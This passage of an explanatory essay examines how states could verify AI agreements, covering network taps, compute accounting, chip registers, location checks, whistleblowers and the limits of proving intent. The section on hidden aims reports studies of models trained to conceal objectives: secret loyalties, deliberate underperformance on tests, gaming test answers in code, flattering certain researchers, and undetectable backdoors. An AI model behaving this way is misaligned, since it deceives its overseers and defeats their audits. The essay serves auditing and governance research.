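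The design also assumes that a cheating state wants to avoid discovery. To stay hidden, it has to get past every check each time it cheats, because the verifier needs to catch it only once.

The system would work like this:

1. A tap hashes all the data that enters or leaves a group of chips, perhaps a few hundred of them. The tap runs no software and does not interpret the data.
2. A glass splitter sends the hashes to both sides. The prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is not sending out anything else.
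3. The prover keeps the original data and writes a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover loads the matching data into three small, isolated clusters inside the data centre. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
5. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the calculation and judges whether the work followed the rules.
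6. If the clusters agree, a very short verdict goes to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

These three clusters replace the single, jointly secured cluster that Baker and colleagues propose. The two sides need to jointly inspect only simple parts, such as splitters and one-way links, which contain no logic that could hide a trick.

Repeating the calculations requires fast AI chips, which are too complicated for anyone to check fully. In Cankaya's design, a simpler trusted device gives the AI chip the inputs but not the result that the prover claimed. A rigged chip therefore cannot return the claimed result without doing the calculation.

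Some information can still leak, because a rigged cluster could send out one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate. They would also need a way to tell cheating from a technical fault, which Cankaya leaves open.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. The complete system is meant to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Taps inside the data centre are harder to build because the traffic there is much heavier, and they would probably have to record only random samples of it.

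Taps on the outer cables do not capture traffic from a training run that stays inside. Cankaya and colleagues say their own tap, which sits on those cables, does not directly prevent covert work and only stops the prover from smuggling out the results. Tapping smaller groups of chips would reveal more, since a large training run would have to send gradients between groups.

The complete system exists only as a working draft. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite prototypes of one component, the physical tap, built by Ulyssean in 2025 and by Amodo in 2026. The design also needs a filter that removes messages hidden in the timing and formatting of network traffic. Researchers have built one from a programmable switch, but nobody has built the fixed-circuit version that Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require.

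### Adding up the computing

Compute accounting asks whether the declared work explains everything the chips could have done. Take a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP a second, that runs at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

If the verifier can measure this total only to within 5%, about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP could go unexplained. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so a training run above that threshold could go undetected. To rule one out, the verifier would need an error below 3.2%. The United States had a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP until January 2025, and an error of up to 32% would have been small enough to rule out a run above it.

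Adding meters reduces random errors but not errors that all the meters share. If every chip had its own meter and each was wrong by 5% in a random direction, the errors would nearly cancel out, leaving the total wrong by about 0.02%. But if all the meters read 5% low, the total would also be 5% low.

Suppose the developer declares 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP for a training run, 0.8 × 10^26 for serving customers and 0.3 × 10^26 for experiments. These add up to 3.1 × 10^26, which seems to account for all the computation, but the declaration could still be false in at least two ways.

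The developer may have overstated how much computing its declared work used. If serving customers took only 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer could have hidden a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Taps can count the requests, and replaying a random sample shows how much computing they needed. The verifier can also check the declared training run by replaying segments of it.

The developer may also have understated the chips' utilisation. If it was really 45%, the extra work would come to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. To check this with power meters, the verifier runs a sample of the declared work on the same type of chip, with the same type of meter, and calculates how much energy all the declared work should have taken. If the data centre used much more, something is missing from the declaration. If that type of meter reads 5% low, it does so in both measurements, so comparing them removes much of the error.

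If these steps reduced the remaining error to 2%, the unexplained computing would fall to about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. The 2% is illustrative, since nobody has shown that a real data centre can achieve it. The same error would add up to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP over a full year, or 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP across three such data centres in 90 days. The verifier therefore needs smaller errors as the monitored fleet grows, or evidence that the unexplained computing could not have been combined into a single run. Traffic limits could provide part of that evidence, because they make it hard to combine small amounts of spare computing on many machines.

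A developer could also declare a wasteful program and secretly run a faster one that gives the same answers. Replaying the declared program would confirm both the answers and the inflated amount of computing. To catch this, the verifier has to know how efficiently the work could have run. Baker and colleagues describe estimating that efficiency, and the expected power draw, as an open problem.

### When training looks like inference

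A verifier that looks for signs of training may miss new methods that don't produce them. *Beyond Training* points out that low-communication training can resemble non-AI work. Inference is changing too, because mixture-of-experts models need less bandwidth for each query.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case because much of its computing is inference, which produces the answers that the model will learn from. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a developer could produce these answers in monitored data centres and calculate the updates on a small number of hidden chips. The monitored chips would be running inference, so their traffic and power use would be those of inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that their traffic limits may not work against reinforcement learning, or against light fine-tuning that changes few weights.

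*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* also proposes three stricter checks, and expects that any one of them would probably make such training impractical with current methods:

- **Fuller accounting.** The verifier accounts for more than 95% of the computing in the monitored data centres. A developer may be able to hide about 5% of its chips elsewhere anyway, so it would gain little from the rest. In the example above, however, 5% is still enough for a run over the European threshold.
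- **Frequent memory wipes.** The verifier makes the chips fill their memory with random data every few minutes, which erases any secretly updated weights. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its drives. Amodo's first test reportedly took about a day for one rack and left more than 100 TB unwiped.
- **Near-exact recomputation.** The verifier repeats a sample of the outputs so precisely that almost nothing can hide in rounding differences. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding exactly for a model with 4 billion parameters, but with a program that isn't yet optimised for speed.

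The essay first called it an open question whether anyone could introduce such checks quickly, but a later note in it calls them feasible at short notice, especially the accounting and recomputation.

Recomputation can detect undeclared reinforcement learning because training keeps changing the weights. If the verifier repeats an answer with the declared weights and gets a different result, the developer has to explain which weights it used. The developer could declare every new version, but that would reveal the training. In Cankaya's system, the prover keeps the original data, so a verifier can recheck old records with better software, and a cheater would have to fool future checks as well as current ones.

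These replies suggest that external measurement can stay useful as training methods change, provided the verifier relies more on accounting and recomputation than on recognising training by its traffic or power use. They are less reassuring if AI systems start to invent new training methods quickly. According to the essay, there is no fundamental reason why limits on communication would still slow AI research in that case.

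A developer could also train on a monitored model's answers without any of these checks catching it. It could run an approved model, declare every answer truthfully and use the answers to train a different model on chips elsewhere, and all the records from the monitored data centre would still be correct.

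## Training runs that nobody declares

A developer could prove every statement it makes about its declared work while training another model in a building that the verifier has never heard of. The argument runs as follows:

1. A valid proof shows that a committed computation took place.
2. The proof would be just as valid if the developer had also run a second computation without committing to it, so no collection of proofs can rule one out.
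3. Training needs chips, and a chip can do only so much work in a given time.
4. If the verifier knows every chip that could have taken part, and knows what each of them was doing, it can infer that there was no other run.
5. If the verifier's list of chips is incomplete, that inference fails, and the proofs give no sign of whether the list is complete.

Even perfect compute accounting can reveal undeclared training runs only on known chips. If a developer has three known data centres and a secret fourth, the figures for the first three will be the same as if the fourth did not exist.

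*Verification for International AI Governance* describes the same asymmetry in arms control. A state can prove that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, but it has no equally simple way to prove that it has none. Inspectors usually start from what the state has declared and look for evidence that contradicts it. In AI, they can also account for chips. Computing power is finite, so the more chips they can account for, the smaller any undeclared run must be.

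### How many chips would a hidden run need?

A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP a second, about the speed of an H100, and runs at 40% utilisation would do this much work in a year:

10^15 × 0.40 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP

Dividing the size of a run by that figure gives the number of chips it needs:

| Size of the run | Chips, if it takes a year | Chips, if it takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
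| 10^24 FLOP (strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty) | about 80 | about 320 |
| 10^25 FLOP (threshold in the EU's AI Act) | about 800 | about 3,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP (former US reporting threshold) | about 8,000 | about 32,000 |

These numbers are small compared with the supply. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If a verifier found 99% of 2 million chips, the missing 20,000 could still perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. To rule out a year-long run of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would have to find all but 800 chips, or 99.96%.

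This is a worst case, because it assumes that one developer has all the missing chips. Many would really be broken, or scattered among small owners, but the verifier cannot tell from a count of missing chips how many are being used together.

### Counting chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, so inspectors can watch it at a few points, whereas a data centre could be almost anywhere. Inspectors would count the chips as they left the factory, and a register would record the owner and location of each one until it was destroyed.

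Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of the register, perhaps using cameras and identifiers that are hard to copy. Suppose the register lists 2 million chips and 8,000 of them are missing. An inspector who asked to see 750 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that its owner could not produce. If only 800 were missing, the inspector would need to ask for about 7,500 to have the same chance.

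One missing chip is weak evidence of a hidden run, because owners also lose chips or throw them away without filling in the forms. If honest owners failed to account for 0.1% of the 2 million chips, 2,000 would be missing, more than enough for a year-long run over the European threshold. The verifier would have to find out what happened to them or accept that it could not rule out a run of that size.

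A register that starts at the factory also leaves out every chip already sold. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. They expect existing chips to be a challenge, though they think inspectors could perhaps trace many of them.

A state might also make chips in secret, which would make any count of known chips misleading. *Verification for International AI Governance* offers a partial answer, which is that a verifier could roughly estimate how much secret production is possible. The more money and skilled staff a country puts into its known factories, the less it has left for secret ones.

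Counting chips at the factory requires access to sensitive commercial sites. Checking trade and banking records is less intrusive, since other governments can collect many of them without the suspected state's consent. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for imports of AI chips that far exceed what a region's declared data centres need, and having banks report unusually large purchases of AI hardware.

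Both ideas have precedents. Under its Blue Lantern programme, the US State Department checks some arms exports before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. In the early 2010s, one bank's report of suspicious activity exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. These cases show that such records can expose hidden dealings, but they don't show what share of secret chip purchases the records would catch.

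### The records are already incomplete

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that people had smuggled the company's advanced AI chips to China.

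The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia was investigating whether the Singapore-based company Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips. Some attempts to inspect shipments had been obstructed. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and had not knowingly broken export controls. The Justice Department was also investigating.

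Nvidia designs these chips and is legally required to control where it exports them. If Nvidia cannot say where they all are, a foreign verifier working from sales records would not be able to either. The testimony alone doesn't show how many chips are missing, so a verifier cannot use it to estimate how large a hidden run might be.

A chip can also be where the records say it is and still be used by someone unexpected. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A register of owners is therefore not enough. Baker and colleagues would require organisations to declare the large clusters they own and those they use, including any they rent from a cloud provider.

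### Checking where a chip is

The simplest way to check where chips are is to send inspectors to the data centre. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start immediately, counting the chips and setting up cameras to check that none are removed. This requires no new technology, but the host has to let foreign inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings.

Newer chips could report their own location instead. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives two milliseconds after the message left, the round trip was at most 600 kilometres, so the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays.

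Remote checks are less intrusive than visits, since nobody enters the building and the verifier may learn only the chip's general location. But they depend on the chip's key staying secret, and Scher and Thiergart think this would probably require better security than existing chips have.

Even a general location can be sensitive, especially for a military. *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore discusses hardware that inspectors could monitor closely without being able to tell exactly where it was.

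In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips, through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the measure was still a bill in mid-November, when senators were considering adding it to the annual defence act. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, though never in writing.

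*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and "periodic" on-site audits would be one of several ways to meet it. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that periodic audits need not be random, and an owner who knows the date can prepare for it. If the audits were annual, 32,000 chips could also finish a run of 10^26 FLOP between visits.

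The bill is meant to stop smuggling, so it would give a verifier only a partial census of chips. The passage that Rehman quotes covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not help China check what American developers were doing with chips in the United States.

Another approach is to make a hidden data centre useless even if nobody finds it. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a new licence, which the verifier grants only for declared work. Whoever issues the licences could also switch off another country's chips, so Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. The approach would not affect older chips that lack this mechanism, and the verifier would still have to monitor chip factories to make sure new chips had it.

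### Satellite images and electricity

Commercial satellites can distinguish objects less than a metre across. Wasil and colleagues say satellite images could reveal specialised cooling units and deliveries of computing equipment, while infrared cameras could pick up heat from the chips. States can collect this evidence without permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already uses satellite images to check states' declarations and plan its visits.

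Satellite images are better at identifying sites to investigate than at showing what happened there. A warm building with large cooling units may be training a model, serving customers or doing work unrelated to AI. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to other evidence, because a state determined to hide a data centre could probably evade them. But hiding one would cost more and involve more people, which would make other kinds of evidence more likely to reveal it.

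A hidden cluster could also be inside a known data centre. To detect this, Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing another IAEA practice, in which inspectors compare a facility with its plans during construction to check for hidden rooms.

Electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing a site can do. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If servers and cooling double that, 800 chips would need about 1.1 megawatts and 8,000 would need about 11 megawatts. The 800 chips would use roughly as much power as 900 American homes do on average, so they would be hard to notice in a city's total consumption. A site drawing 11 megawatts could also be one of many kinds of factory.

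Wasil and colleagues accept that coarse energy measurements may catch only large violations. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected officials of exaggerating the growth. Such a comparison can show that something is wrong with a national total, but not which building is responsible. Finer measurements would require meters near the site or stolen grid data, both of which are more intrusive than a satellite.

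### People who know about the run

Large training runs need many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed in the GPT-4 paper, 529 in the Llama 3 paper and 1,254 in the Gemini paper. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice an undeclared run, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres.

If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a secret run, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With only 20 people, it would be about 18%. Real decisions aren't independent, because a government that wanted to keep a run secret would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues therefore say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are.

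Governments can make reporting more likely by paying whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. A person who reported a secret government project would take a much greater risk, so money alone might not be enough.

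Interviews can help in a country where contacting a foreign inspector would be dangerous. If inspectors regularly meet many employees in person, the authorities cannot easily prevent a whistleblower from reaching them or tell who spoke up. Interviews may also expose contradictions in the accounts of people trying to hide the same thing. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list, to keep inspectors from using the interviews to collect trade secrets. They advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

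Intelligence agencies do not need the other side's cooperation, because they can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But espionage is the most hostile of these methods, and an agency may be unable to share its evidence without exposing the source. A country with weak intelligence services would have to decide whether to believe a country with stronger ones.

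Governments could start using all three methods sooner than chip registers or remote location checks. The methods could also expose attempts to defeat those technical checks, since tampering with chips or falsifying a register takes people too. They may become less effective over time. Baker and colleagues expect that AI could take over much of the engineering, leaving fewer people who know about a run, though builders, maintenance staff and managers would probably remain.

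### Smaller sites and cheaper training

A training run can be spread across several sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centres, and assumes for planning purposes that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency. The 8,000 chips for a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP could then be divided among 20 sites of 400 chips, each drawing about 0.6 megawatts on the earlier assumptions.

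Satellite images and electricity records are much less useful when the verifier has to notice many ordinary-looking buildings instead of one large one. Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement between rival states might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. That would bring in universities, hospitals and companies that have nothing to do with leading AI models, making the agreement more intrusive and more expensive.

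Chip registers are less affected when training is spread over many places, because the 8,000 chips still have to come from a factory and people still have to install them. Baker and colleagues therefore expect chain-of-custody checks and whistleblowers to remain useful. But they suggest exempting people who own only a few chips, and the more generous the exemption, the more chips the register would miss.

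Better training methods are a harder problem, because they reduce the number of chips a run needs. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given ability halves every year and that chips double in speed over three years. A model that needs 8,000 chips running for a year today would need only 500 for the same time three years later. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would no longer cover that run, and a verifier who lowered the limit to cover it would have to find a group of chips one-sixteenth the size.

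Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot keep a given ability out of reach forever. They think it could instead be used to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production or large experiments with new training methods, but Baker and colleagues warn that this would be costly.

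### Undeclared models at a known company

A verifier may know a company well and still not know about all its models. Baker and colleagues point out that testing public products would not reveal a model a company uses only for its own research, or one a government uses for cyberattacks or disinformation.

Accounting for the company's known chips is the best check on such models, provided the verifier includes rented ones. Baker and colleagues add two simpler checks. Auditors can compare the company's spending with the work it has declared, and ask whether that work makes commercial sense. For example, they would have reason to question a leading AI company's claim that it spent $1 billion of computing on weather forecasts.

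None of these checks is precise enough to find every model. A company can make a new version of a declared model with a little extra training, which may use less computing than the measurement error. To find such versions, the verifier would depend mostly on employees and internal documents. It could reasonably look for a second large training run, but a promise that the company has no other version of any model would be almost impossible to check.

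### Could large runs become detectable?

*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort, even if distributed training works well and methods improve quickly. Baker and colleagues also think states could eventually be confident that nobody was breaking such rules on a large scale. They found a plausible response to every problem they identified, though many of the technologies still have to be built and tested.

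Much of the same research also gives reasons for doubt. Millions of chips are already in use, no complete register of them exists, and a hidden run would need fewer of them as training becomes more efficient. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about verification if governments will allow enough access, but they still call it difficult to show that no large training run is taking place. They also say that most of the methods they examined need years of development.

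How much doubt is acceptable depends on what a cheater could gain. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. States waited decades to agree to a ban on chemical weapons, until they had a way to verify it. If governments come to see a secret AI model as a decisive military advantage, they will probably want stronger evidence of compliance than they would for a rule about commercial safety.

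Those who expect verifiers to detect undeclared training seem right about the largest runs. Finishing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips, 45 megawatts and probably hundreds of people. With a good register of new chips, regular inspections and active intelligence services, a verifier would have several chances to notice such a run. Those who doubt that verifiers can detect undeclared training have the better case when the run is 10^25 FLOP spread over a year on 800 older chips, especially if the chips are in several places. A careful verifier should therefore state the size of run it could have detected and the chips it could account for, instead of certifying that no undeclared training took place.

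## Why proofs do not reach a developer's intent

A verifier could account for every chip and training run and still not know what the developer wants its models for. A developer's intent is its purpose in building or keeping a capability. This is easy to confuse with the training objective, the formula that scores a model's answers during training, such as the squared error in the earlier toy model.

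If the computation were practical, a developer could commit to such a formula and prove that training followed it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) discusses proofs of this kind as a way for an honest trainer to convince a client that it ran a standard algorithm correctly. But the formula rewards the same answers whatever the developer plans to do with the model.

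### Two developers, one computation

Suppose two companies each train a model to find flaws in software. Both start from the same open model, use the same 50,000 programs with known flaws, and give the model one point for identifying a real flaw and nothing otherwise. Both also use the same random seed and the same type of chip, with repeatable arithmetic, so they end up with identical weights. The first company reports the flaws its model finds to the software's maintainers. The second keeps them secret and uses them to break into other people's computers.

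A training proof, a replay, a signed hardware report or a verified test score would come out the same for both companies. The argument applies to any capability with more than one use:

1. A proof about a computation depends only on the program, its inputs and its results.
2. Two developers with different purposes can run the same program on the same inputs and get the same results.
3. Any proof that one of them can produce, the other can produce too.
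4. A verifier who receives such a proof therefore cannot tell from it which purpose the developer has.

In terms of probability, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one of them:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the purpose is attack ÷ chance of the evidence if the purpose is defence)

If a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is planning attacks, a valid proof leaves that estimate at 10%, because a company that is planning attacks is just as likely to produce one as a company that isn't.

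Stronger cryptography would not reveal a developer's intent, because the proof already establishes its claim, and that claim is not about intent. Adding a statement of purpose to the commitment would not help either. If a developer committed to a file containing the words "for defence only", that would prove only that the file existed.

Many other capabilities have both good and bad uses. A model that predicts how poisonous a molecule is can help a drug company discard dangerous candidates or help a weapons maker choose them. A developer's purpose can also change after training. If a new owner buys the first software company and starts selling the flaws to criminals, the weights will be the same and the old proofs will still be valid.

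### Does purpose leave traces?

Real developers with different purposes would rarely run identical computations. An attacker probably has particular targets, so it might train its model on the software they use. It might also reward the model for avoiding detection, which a defender has less reason to do. The attacker's staff would write plans, budgets and messages, and the trained model might behave in ways that make sense only for an attack.

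This objection limits the argument above. Proofs cannot distinguish two developers who run the same computation, but many developers will not take the trouble to make their computations match. Suppose a memo listing foreign power stations as targets would turn up at 30% of companies planning attacks and at 1% of defensive companies, which might list systems they worry about. If the chance of an attack plan were 10% beforehand, finding such a memo would multiply the odds by 30, from 1:9 to 30:9, and raise the chance to about 77%.

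A proof can provide some of this evidence. For example, a developer could commit to its reward rule and show in zero knowledge that the rule gives no points for avoiding detection. This would exclude one way of training a model for attacks, and the rest of the rule would stay private.

However, a developer planning attacks can train exactly as a defender would if it knows what the verifier will check. The resulting model will be less suited to attacks, but the difference may be small for finding flaws, since attackers and defenders need the model to do the same task. The developer could also add what is missing later, with extra training that would probably be too small to detect through compute accounting. Checks on data and rewards are therefore most useful where training like a defender would make the model much less useful to an attacker.

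Internal documents are harder to disguise, because people working on a plan have to tell each other about it, but they are also hard to check privately. A developer could commit to 10,000 documents and prove that none of them names a foreign power station. It couldn't prove that its staff had written no others, and the documents would omit plans that people only discussed aloud. Hidden data centres pose a similar problem, but there investigators can count chips. A search for particular words would also miss a plan that used different ones, so an investigator would want to read the documents and ask about anything odd. Whistleblowers and interviews can supply some of what the documents leave out.

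The UN Scientific Advisory Board's list of what verifiers could check about AI includes computing capacity, data and location, but not purpose. The closest item is whether somebody is using a system in a particular industry, such as healthcare, finance or the military. That wouldn't distinguish the two companies in the example, because both search software for flaws.

### Looking for a hidden aim in the weights

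To test how well auditors can recover a concealed aim from a finished model, researchers train a model to have the aim and deny it, then ask auditors who don't know the aim to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) with a model that secretly tried to exploit errors in its scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. It also cites a second 2025 exercise, in which questioning models from outside was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

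In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty in a model and found that questioning the model from outside mostly missed it, while an automated scan of the training data flagged suspicious examples.

These results suggest that auditors need access to the developer's secrets, but a larger comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues complicates that conclusion. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a slight preference for Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The auditor, an AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each version and set of tools, and counted an audit as a success if any guess was right.

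| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus text for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus asking the model to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, a helper model wrote varied prompts for the auditor, who did not need access to the weights or activations. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate on the easiest targets from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest targets, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

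More access therefore doesn't guarantee a better audit, partly because the auditor often had a useful clue but failed to interpret it. In one case, a tool that reads activations showed that the model was responding to the format of programming contests. This was closely related to the model's hidden habit of writing code that gave the expected test answers without solving the problem, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the habit. A better auditor might learn more from the same tool.

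The comparison also doesn't show that outside questioning is enough. The three best setups used prompting methods that an ordinary chat window doesn't offer, so a developer would have to provide them. None of the tools gave the auditor the training data, where Lamerton and Roger's scan found the evidence. An audit could also count as a success when only one of its ten guesses was right, and a regulator would have to find out which one before accusing anyone.

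Auditors may be unable to find some aims. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some simple types of model can contain backdoors that no efficient test will detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that methods for understanding the inner workings of current large models are still too weak to verify those workings reliably to other parties.

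Finding a hidden aim would not show whether the developer intended it. The developer might have planted it, an employee or outsider might have tampered with the data, or it might have emerged from a badly designed reward. Conversely, the second software company's model has no hidden aim. It finds flaws when asked, exactly as the first company's model does, and only the people using the results are hostile.

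The best evidence about those people is probably in their messages and plans. A developer could let auditors examine weights inside a TEE, as Pour Demain's trial did with an open model, because the auditors can agree beforehand on what information can leave it. An investigation into purpose is harder to confine because the investigator doesn't know in advance which documents will matter and needs to read many, including some that reveal the secrets the developer wanted to protect.

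### How weapons treaties deal with purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 faces the same difficulty, since a laboratory may grow a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine or a weapon. The convention relies on a rule called the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a report from the negotiations, explains that the convention bans everything relevant to biological weapons unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The ban doesn't become outdated, because it also covers undiscovered microbes.

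Verification has been perhaps the most contentious subject of the past 25 years for the Biological Weapons Convention, according to CBW Events. The convention still lacks verification, so accusations about purpose are hard to settle. In 2022, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) lists these accusations among the events that brought states back to discussing verification.

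States are still mostly negotiating what to discuss. In February 2026, they agreed that their 2027 review conference should set up a working group on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about which parts of the convention it should cover. By late August they had settled nearly all of that text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The current working group's last session was due in December, and Italy's ambassador warned that the whole process could collapse without an agreement.

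The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a ban based on purpose can be verified. Chlorine was a weapon in the First World War and is now an ingredient in many ordinary products, so the convention defines weapons partly by purpose. Its text, published by the OPCW, the organisation that carries out its inspections, exempts toxic chemicals intended for permitted purposes "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, gives the same definition. Inspectors visit facilities that handle listed chemicals and check what is there.

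The test of types and quantities makes part of the question about purpose measurable. If a water company says it needs ten tonnes of chlorine a year to treat its water but has 500 tonnes in storage, an inspector can see that the explanation doesn't fit without knowing what the managers were thinking. But the test catches only plans that need an unusual type or amount of material, so someone who could do harm with the ordinary ten tonnes would pass.

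Nuclear inspectors work in a similar way. The IAEA describes itself as an independent technical organisation, not a political actor. It checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons, and reports the facts to its Board of Governors, which uses them to make decisions. In 2026 its head, Rafael Grossi, acknowledged that Iran had clearly declared that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons, but he said that "intentions are not enough" and called for very strong verification, according to Naharnet's *'Very strong' nuclear verification needed in Iran, IAEA head says*.

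An AI verifier could check whether the type and quantity of a model's work fit its declared purpose. Suppose a company declares that it uses its flaw-finding model only to protect its own two million lines of code. If proofs or network records show that the model examined 500 million lines, the company would need to explain the discrepancy. The verifier could learn this total without reading any of the code.

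Intent is harder to infer from an AI model than from nuclear material. An inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, which is usually much higher for weapons than for power station fuel. A model that finds security flaws may be equally useful for defence and attack, and copying it takes minutes. *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore predicts that agreements to share AI knowledge or chips will depend mainly on whether the recipient can show that it won't use them against the sender. Privacy-preserving tools might help a little, but the sending state would still have to decide whether it could tolerate the risk of misuse.

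### Rules that do not depend on intent

Because intent is hard to verify, a regulator or treaty can instead set rules about what verifiers can observe. Each kind of rule leaves out something that a ban on bad intentions would cover.

The most direct substitute is a rule about conduct. A regulator could require both software companies to report every flaw to the program's maintainer within seven days. Each company would commit to a daily log of what its model found, and the regulator would compare the log with receipts from the maintainers. The regulator would also need evidence that the log was complete, perhaps from compute accounting and network taps. The second company could no longer secretly stockpile flaws, whatever its motives. But it could still use each flaw for up to seven days without breaking the rule. A shorter deadline would reduce that advantage but give honest companies less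 time to check whether a flaw was real.

A capability limit is simpler than a ban based on purpose because it applies to everyone. A treaty might forbid any model that scores above 60 on an agreed test of finding flaws. The verifier would then need only the score, though it would still be hard to show that a model wasn't hiding its ability. The limit would also take the best tool away from defenders, while attackers outside the treaty could keep theirs. Negotiators would have to judge whether 60 was the right number. A ban based on purpose would avoid that problem by allowing any capability that people used well.

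Developers could also publish a binding specification before training begins. It might require the model to refuse to examine a program unless the user shows that they own it or have the owner's permission. Auditors could then test whether the model refuses, so some of the developer's stated purpose would become testable behaviour. Publishing early also stops the developer from rewriting the promise to fit the finished model. However, the specification covers only situations that its writers thought of, and the developer still has the weights. The developer could train a private copy to stop refusing while the public version kept passing every test. Any part of the specification about the company's own plans would still be only a promise.

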